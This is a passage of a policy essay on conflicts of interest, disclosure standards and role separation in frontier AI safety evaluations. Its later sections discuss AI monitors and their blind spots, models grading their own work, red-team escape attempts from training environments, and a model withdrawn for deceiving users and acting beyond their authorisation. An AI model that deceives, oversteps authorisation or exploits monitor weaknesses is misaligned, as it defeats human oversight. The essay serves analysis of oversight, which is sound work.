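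Disclosing the funding in the original paper would have revealed only part of the conflict of interest, since Epoch had also given OpenAI the solutions and agreed by contract to keep the arrangement secret. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### What medical journals ask

Leading medical journals share a disclosure form maintained by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the work, however long ago they received it, and their other relevant interests from the past 36 months. These include grants, consulting fees, payments for expert testimony, patents, shares and share options. The committee's guidelines also tell authors to describe the sponsor's part in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding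 to submit it, and to say whether they had access to the data.

The form does not require amounts, so a reader can't tell a $500 lecture fee from $500,000 in consulting income. Authors also omit payments. In 2018 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of articles. He resigned within days. The reporters could check his disclosures against a federal database in which companies must report what they pay doctors, but no such database exists for payments to AI assessors.

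Researchers have also studied whether disclosures influence medical readers. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were much less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary named a drug company as the funder, and they discounted rigorous trials about as heavily as weak ones. In an experiment that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran at an emergency medicine journal, however, reviewers who received the authors' disclosures rated papers about the same as reviewers who did not.

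The physicians may have had little other information, while the reviewers had the whole paper and may have trusted themselves to find its faults. Neither group used the disclosure to decide which parts of a study deserved more suspicion. A disclosure helps with that decision if it describes what the funder could change, but not if it only names the funder.

### Standards for AI evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside assessors. Only three gave any details of how the company or its assessors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. These details tended to be about people hired to provide a human score for comparison, rather than the main evaluators. Seven reports specified the assessors' access and resources, and none stated what change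 to the model would make the report's findings out of date.

Reports by outside evaluators were no better at disclosing conflicts of interest. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero for disclosing matters such as how evaluators were selected and paid. The only three reports that received any credit came from Cohere and Google. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and the sample predates METR's more recent practice of disclosing a developer's right to approve its text.

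Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" covering who the assessors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the result. An assessor could meet the standard with an unflattering answer, for instance by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. The card is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and Staufer and colleagues leave that problem to outside scrutiny and the law.

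*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard addresses selective reporting well. Developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, what result would have disproved their conclusion, and whether they registered that result in advance. They should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and report any notable disagreement about them.

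STREAM's checklist has no item on pay or shares, so a developer could satisfy all of it without mentioning that the report's authors would receive a bonus at launch. McCaslin and colleagues are more concerned with whether readers can judge the evidence. That focus is reasonable for a benchmark with a clear scoring rule, but less adequate for the overall conclusion about risk, which STREAM also covers.

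The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, covers relations with developers in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio helped write the standard and publishes how it applies the main points. SecureBio sometimes asks developers to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the result. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in the report.

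SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and identify confidential business information. Developers cannot remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent the developer from presenting SecureBio's findings out of context. These are SecureBio's promises, and other members may apply AEF-1 differently.

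| Standard | Money | Equity | Access | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Funding or its absence, in every public report | Covered only as another potential conflict | Model versions, time allowed, and whether access was adequate | Assessor controls the text, and states whether redactions affect its conclusions |
| Audit Cards | Funding sources and incentives | Covered by conflicts of interest | Level of access, computing, time and funding | Contract terms and any independent review |
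| STREAM | No item | No item | Exact model version, active safeguards and method of drawing out abilities | No item, but an outside body can vouch for details too dangerous to publish |
| Medical journals' form and guidelines | All support for the study, and other payments over 36 months | Shares and share options | Whether the authors could see the data | Sponsor's role in the writing and the decision to submit |

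None of the AI standards covers equity as directly as the medical journals' disclosure rules do, even though shares are probably the largest stake that many people who write safety reports have. STREAM and AEF-1 complement each other, because STREAM would expose a missing test run and AEF-1 would expose a developer's power to edit the result. A developer or assessor could follow both, add the journals' question about shares, and report the amounts.

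### A model disclosure statement

The following statement combines these requirements, using an invented company, Larkfield, and its model, Heron. Each passage gives readers a fact they can use to adjust how they interpret a particular part of the report.

> Five of the six authors own shares or options in Larkfield, worth between $40,000 and $2.8 million each at the latest valuation. The two authors who wrote the chapter on cyberattacks will each receive a $60,000 bonus if Heron launches by 31 March.

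Readers can't work out from these amounts exactly how much to discount each judgement, but they know to be most sceptical of those in the cyber chapter. They can check whether that chapter describes ambiguous results more generously than the others, and ask why Larkfield kept a bonus it could have cancelled.

> The head of product chose the three dangers the authors assessed. The authors asked to add manipulation of users, but she refused because testing for it would have delayed the launch by five weeks.

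The report's omission of manipulation therefore gives readers no reason to change their estimate of how dangerous Heron is in that respect. Because they know that the schedule limited the assessment, they may reasonably look for other signs of haste.

> We started 40 runs of the biology test on five versions of Heron. Thirty finished, and three of these raised an alarm. We abandoned the other ten, five of which had already raised an alarm. The annex gives the date, version and reason for each run.

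The alarm rate is 10% among the finished runs alone, but at least 20% in the full record. If the runs were independent and the team abandoned them for reasons unrelated to the results, five or more of the eight alarms would fall among the ten abandoned runs only about 1.5% of the time. This is reason to suspect that somebody stopped runs because of their results. Readers can use the annex to test a more innocent explanation, such as an early version of Heron that crashed often and raised most of the alarms.

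> Larkfield's lawyers and communications staff could change any sentence, and they made 23 changes. Nineteen removed confidential details and four altered a description of risk. The annex gives the original wording of those four.

Readers can compare the two versions and see whether the changes made Heron sound safer. They can also attribute the remaining descriptions to the authors. But authors who know the communications staff will read a draft may soften it themselves, and a list of edits would not show that.

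> We withheld the amount of computing we used to train Heron and two test questions that could help someone make a pathogen. A public testing institute has read the questions and confirms that they test what we claim. Nobody outside Larkfield has seen the computing figure. Without that figure, we would rate the risk of sabotage as low instead of very low.

Readers who trust the institute can accept the biology test without seeing every question. The step from "low" to "very low" depends on Larkfield alone, so a sceptical reader can accept the rest of the argument and stop at "low".

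> Larkfield asked each author privately whether the evidence supports release, and promised in writing not to penalise anyone for their answer. Five said yes. The sixth, who would receive a launch bonus, said the results on cyberattacks do not support release, and her reasons are in the annex.

Her dissent goes against her financial interest, because she stands to lose $60,000 if Larkfield accepts her view and misses the date. It deserves more weight than the same objection from a rival. The five favourable answers are stronger evidence than a statement that nobody objected, because Larkfield asked each author separately, but at least four of those five authors own shares.

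## Separating the roles of author, tester and decision-maker

Disclosing Larkfield's conflicts of interest helps readers, but the invented company could also have divided the work so that people with a strong interest in the launch did less of the assessing. A developer has five jobs to divide:

- building the model and its safeguards;
- producing evidence, which includes designing, running and scoring the tests;
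- writing the safety case or risk report, which means choosing the evidence and arguing from it;
- challenging that argument;
- deciding whether to release the model.

### Which roles to keep apart

Having one person both judge the evidence and decide on release is especially dangerous, because that person feels pressure to avoid a delay while weighing the risks. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather might stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, supported them. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's executives conferred privately, and one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol approved the launch. Challenger broke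 apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

Whoever writes a safety case shouldn't also be the one to challenge it. Authors who reread their own argument tend to miss the same gap twice, so a developer that leaves the challenge to the author has in effect skipped it. The people who run a test also shouldn't decide what counts as a pass, since they could choose the threshold after seeing how the model performs. OpenAI came close to combining these last two jobs when it advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the role included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds.

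Having the same people build and test a model is safer than combining other roles. Builders know which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities, while a tester who has never worked with it may miss a dangerous ability. If someone else sets the pass mark and keeps a complete log of the tests, the builders have less opportunity to misuse their position.

Separating the roles loses knowledge and also takes time. A challenger who joins at the end may need weeks to understand what the builders already know, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that release cycles had "come down greatly", in a comment quoted in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety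 leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his complaint that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

A developer can recover some of this time by letting the challengers start during training, when they can still ask for tests that take weeks. Challengers who start early may become too familiar with the team they are supposed to criticise, so at least one challenger should not see the case until it is finished.

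### Anthropic's review procedure

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, the company's own staff draft the risk reports, do most of the challenging and make the decision. After in-house experts draft a report, other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore see what internal critics said, even if the executives disagreed with them.

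The Responsible Scaling Officer holds several roles that would be safer divided among different people. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives reports of violations. The board must approve any changes to the policy, and employees can report a violation to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member.

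Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". Anthropic decides whether a model has reached it, although the board or the trust can independently declare the redactions significant. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the bar needs no outside review unless the trust requests one.

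Outside reviews may also come too late to influence the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. The board normally receives a report after the executives have approved it, so the comments could arrive a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust do theirs.

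About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a check could reveal that the company skipped a step, but it wouldn't cover whether a risk report's argument was sound.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* assigns the internal review to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group recommends safeguards, senior executives accept or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its members included several technical leaders and chief executive Sam Altman, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so Altman would have been overseeing his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it a committee of board members without him and gave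 it the power to delay a launch.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

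Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Three vetoes are much stronger than one only if the people who hold them judge independently. Suppose each would block an unsafe run 60% of the time. An unsafe run would get past all three 6.4% of the time (0.4^3) if they decided independently, but 40% of the time, the same as with a single veto, if they always followed the same superior's view.

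OpenAI's reporting lines make that a realistic worry. In July 2026 the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president who also led alignment research, according to Gizmodo. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese leads both research and safety and reports to Chen, the chief research officer. If so, the head of safety and the research lead may have the same boss. Safety staff who work closely with researchers learn about problems sooner, but the arrangement is a poor basis for a veto.

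OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. It says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not specify who must review them.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. The decision is good evidence that internal testers can stop a release. But a model that misleads its users is also a worse product, and according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A harder test of the testers' influence would be a model that customers want and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

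Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, the model can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The framework names internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that review the company's plans for dealing with such models. It doesn't require an outside reviewer or say how independent council members must be of the team that built the model.

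### Whether pay depends on the launch

Anthropic's chief executive and senior executives at OpenAI can stop a release, and none of the three companies' frameworks requires these executives' pay to be independent of the launch. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company, but it sets no such condition for the two executives who approve the report. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer was Sam McCandlish, and Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, took over in October 2024. Founders usually hold large stakes in their companies, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

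European Union law requires banks to pay staff who control risk according to how well they do that job, regardless of the results of the business they oversee. AI developers could pay their testers and challengers in the same way, with a fixed salary and no launch bonus. Shares are harder to replace because they make up so much of the pay at AI companies, but a developer could give its safety staff cash or a broad stock-market fund instead.

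Research on the 2008 financial crisis gives some support for powerful, well-paid risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Neither study shows that these arrangements caused the better results, since cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint strong risk officers.

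OpenAI's September guidelines link pay to safety indirectly. The managers in charge of a training run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but if their ratings fall whenever an incident comes to light, they also have a reason to classify incidents as minor. The company could reduce this temptation by judging managers on how quickly they report incidents and having someone else grade the severity.

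### Internal audit that reports to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work as its managers claim. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI developers set up such teams and have them report to the board. The team would check, for example, that the test log is complete and that safeguards described in the safety case are switched on, but it would not write the case or run the tests. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months, and an internal auditor with access to every platform could have found this much sooner.

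The WorldCom fraud shows why it matters who auditors report to. In 2002, internal auditors at the American telecommunications company uncovered about $3.8 billion in improperly recorded expenses. Their manager, Cynthia Cooper, reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who had directed the fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. She took the findings to the chair of the board's audit committee, and WorldCom dismissed Sullivan. Cooper exposed the fraud despite reporting to Sullivan, but a less determined auditor might have agreed to postpone the audit.

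Reporting directly to the board can also make auditors more timid. In an experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), experienced internal auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk of fraud to the audit committee instead of to managers, and they gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have feared that managers would punish them for alarming the board. A developer whose auditors report to the board should therefore prevent managers from setting the auditors' pay or dismissing them.

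### A team that argues against release

A developer could follow Leveson's advice by paying a team to argue that a model is unsafe, but a team that earned a bonus only for stopping a launch would exaggerate. A bonus for each serious flaw that someone outside both teams confirms would be better, and it should be the same whether the developer cancels the launch or repairs the flaw in an afternoon.

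Experiments give mixed support for appointing people to disagree. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied on an expert's recommendation alone. But in experiments by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), people had fewer original ideas when they faced someone playing devil's advocate than when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed. The role-play also led some of them to think of new arguments for their original view. These were mostly short exercises with students, not months of work by specialists. Still, a developer would do well to recruit people who actually doubt that the model is safe.

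It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an internal opposing team is trying. Anthropic's policy provides a useful way to judge a team that attacks the company's safeguards. By the time its models can automate research, the company plans to have an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programme combined. Those participants are outsiders paid for the flaws they find, so they have a strong incentive to look hard. If they keep finding serious jailbreaks that the internal team missed, the internal team is either not skilled enough or not trying hard enough.

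### Recorded dissent

OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents and pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the project has failed and explains why. People who would hesitate to tell a manager that a training run is dangerous may find it easier to describe how an imaginary disaster happened.

A dissent is most useful if decision-makers read it before they decide and have to answer it. OpenAI used a similar process with outside reviewers when it prepared gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download and modify. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat its experiments on how dangerous the model might become with malicious training, so the company asked them to review its methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that their comments led to changes in the experiments. OpenAI made the final decision, but it published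 which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge its reasons. A developer could publish its employees' objections in the same format, without naming the employees.

A record of dissent doesn't stop a launch, and an empty record may only mean that people were afraid to write in it. The Larkfield method of asking each author separately helps show whether they agree or are afraid to object.

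### Protection for staff who talk to assessors

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In health care, where such employees can most often claim part of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41% of the frauds. Rewards therefore seem to bring out information that protection alone does not.

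Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible breaches anonymously and commits the company to protecting them from retaliation. It also rules out contracts that stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further for employees responsible for managing critical safety risks by forbidding developers to punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues.

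Neither arrangement clearly covers an employee who answers an outside assessor's questions about an ordinary weakness in a test. Written rules could treat anything an employee tells a named assessor within the agreed scope as authorised disclosure. Staff have particular reason to want such rules after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use AI models to produce evidence, to challenge reports and to monitor other models. Nobody knows whether a model can have a stake in a verdict the way a shareholder does. But researchers have measured a tendency that resembles one, called self-preference, in which a model judging text scores its own higher than equally good text from elsewhere.

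Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those of other models or people. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own text also grew. Familiarity may be enough to explain this preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that model judges favoured text they considered more predictable, whether or not they had written it, and a model's own text is predictable to it.

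*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine AI judges on more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, using human ratings to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own answers, and those of other models in their respective families, higher than the quality justified. A developer therefore can't remove this bias by having an older model from the same family grade a new one.

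Some apparent self-preference is justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Stronger models mostly preferred their own answers when those were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this harmful preference. A risk report has no answer key, so its readers can't tell justified self-preference from the harmful kind.

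In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that a model's review also depends on how the developer presents the material. Models monitoring coding agents missed more risky or incorrect actions when these appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. A developer can easily apply this finding by always giving the material to a fresh copy of the model.

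### What Anthropic and OpenAI delegate to their models

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. If Claude overrates its contribution, the figure is too high. That would err on the side of caution by making automation look closer than it is, but it would also make Anthropic's product look more impressive. Human researchers could rate a random sample of the same tasks to find out how large the error is.

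Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of part of the report. thezvi notes that the model raised a concern the blog's author shared, that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on those measures. Readers can check an objection like this for themselves, so it is useful whoever makes it, but the model's general verdict that the section was honest deserves much less weight.

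Claude also does much of the daily monitoring. According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.6 looks for signs of misbehaviour in the output of Anthropic's internal AI agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 checks a sample of their potentially consequential actions. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 and passes the most worrying cases to human researchers, who read about 50 a week. In two of the categories Anthropic measured, this stage also discarded most of the real problems.

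OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments and reach the internet. This is one of the better uses of a model as a tester, because a successful escape is easy to verify without relying on a judge the model could flatter. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked the ability or may not have tried.

### Shared blind spots

Even a model with no preference for its own work can be a poor check on a similar model, because the two may miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*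 (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities improve, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the sabotage attempts in a set of records, and the second checks everything the first one passed. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 1% of the attempts. If the second monitor misses 60% of those the first missed, both miss 6%, and a developer that assumed independence would underestimate the share of undetected attempts sixfold.

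Anthropic asked several of its models, including Mythos 5, to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring system, and none named the ones the company already knew about. This may mean that a misaligned model wouldn't have known how to evade the monitors, which would be reassuring, but it could also mean that the same models would be little help in finding weaknesses Anthropic doesn't know about. A METR employee who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, though none as serious as those already known.

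The problem gets worse if models develop their own aims. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers carefully consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems manipulated it. A model that helped train its successor, grade the successor's tests and draft the risk report would hold three of the five roles.

Using another company's model as the judge removes some self-preference, but research on correlated errors suggests it won't remove all shared blind spots, so people have to check some of the work themselves. If researchers read only the cases that the monitors flag, they can find false alarms but not problems the monitors missed. They should also read a random sample of the cases that the monitors passed. If they read 300 of these and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed cases contain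 a problem they would recognise.

A random sample that size will almost certainly miss an act of sabotage that occurs once in a million records. A developer can instead plant invented examples and count how many the monitors catch. People who didn't build the monitors should write these examples, without help from the models under test. Otherwise, the examples may include only the kinds of sabotage that the monitors already detect.
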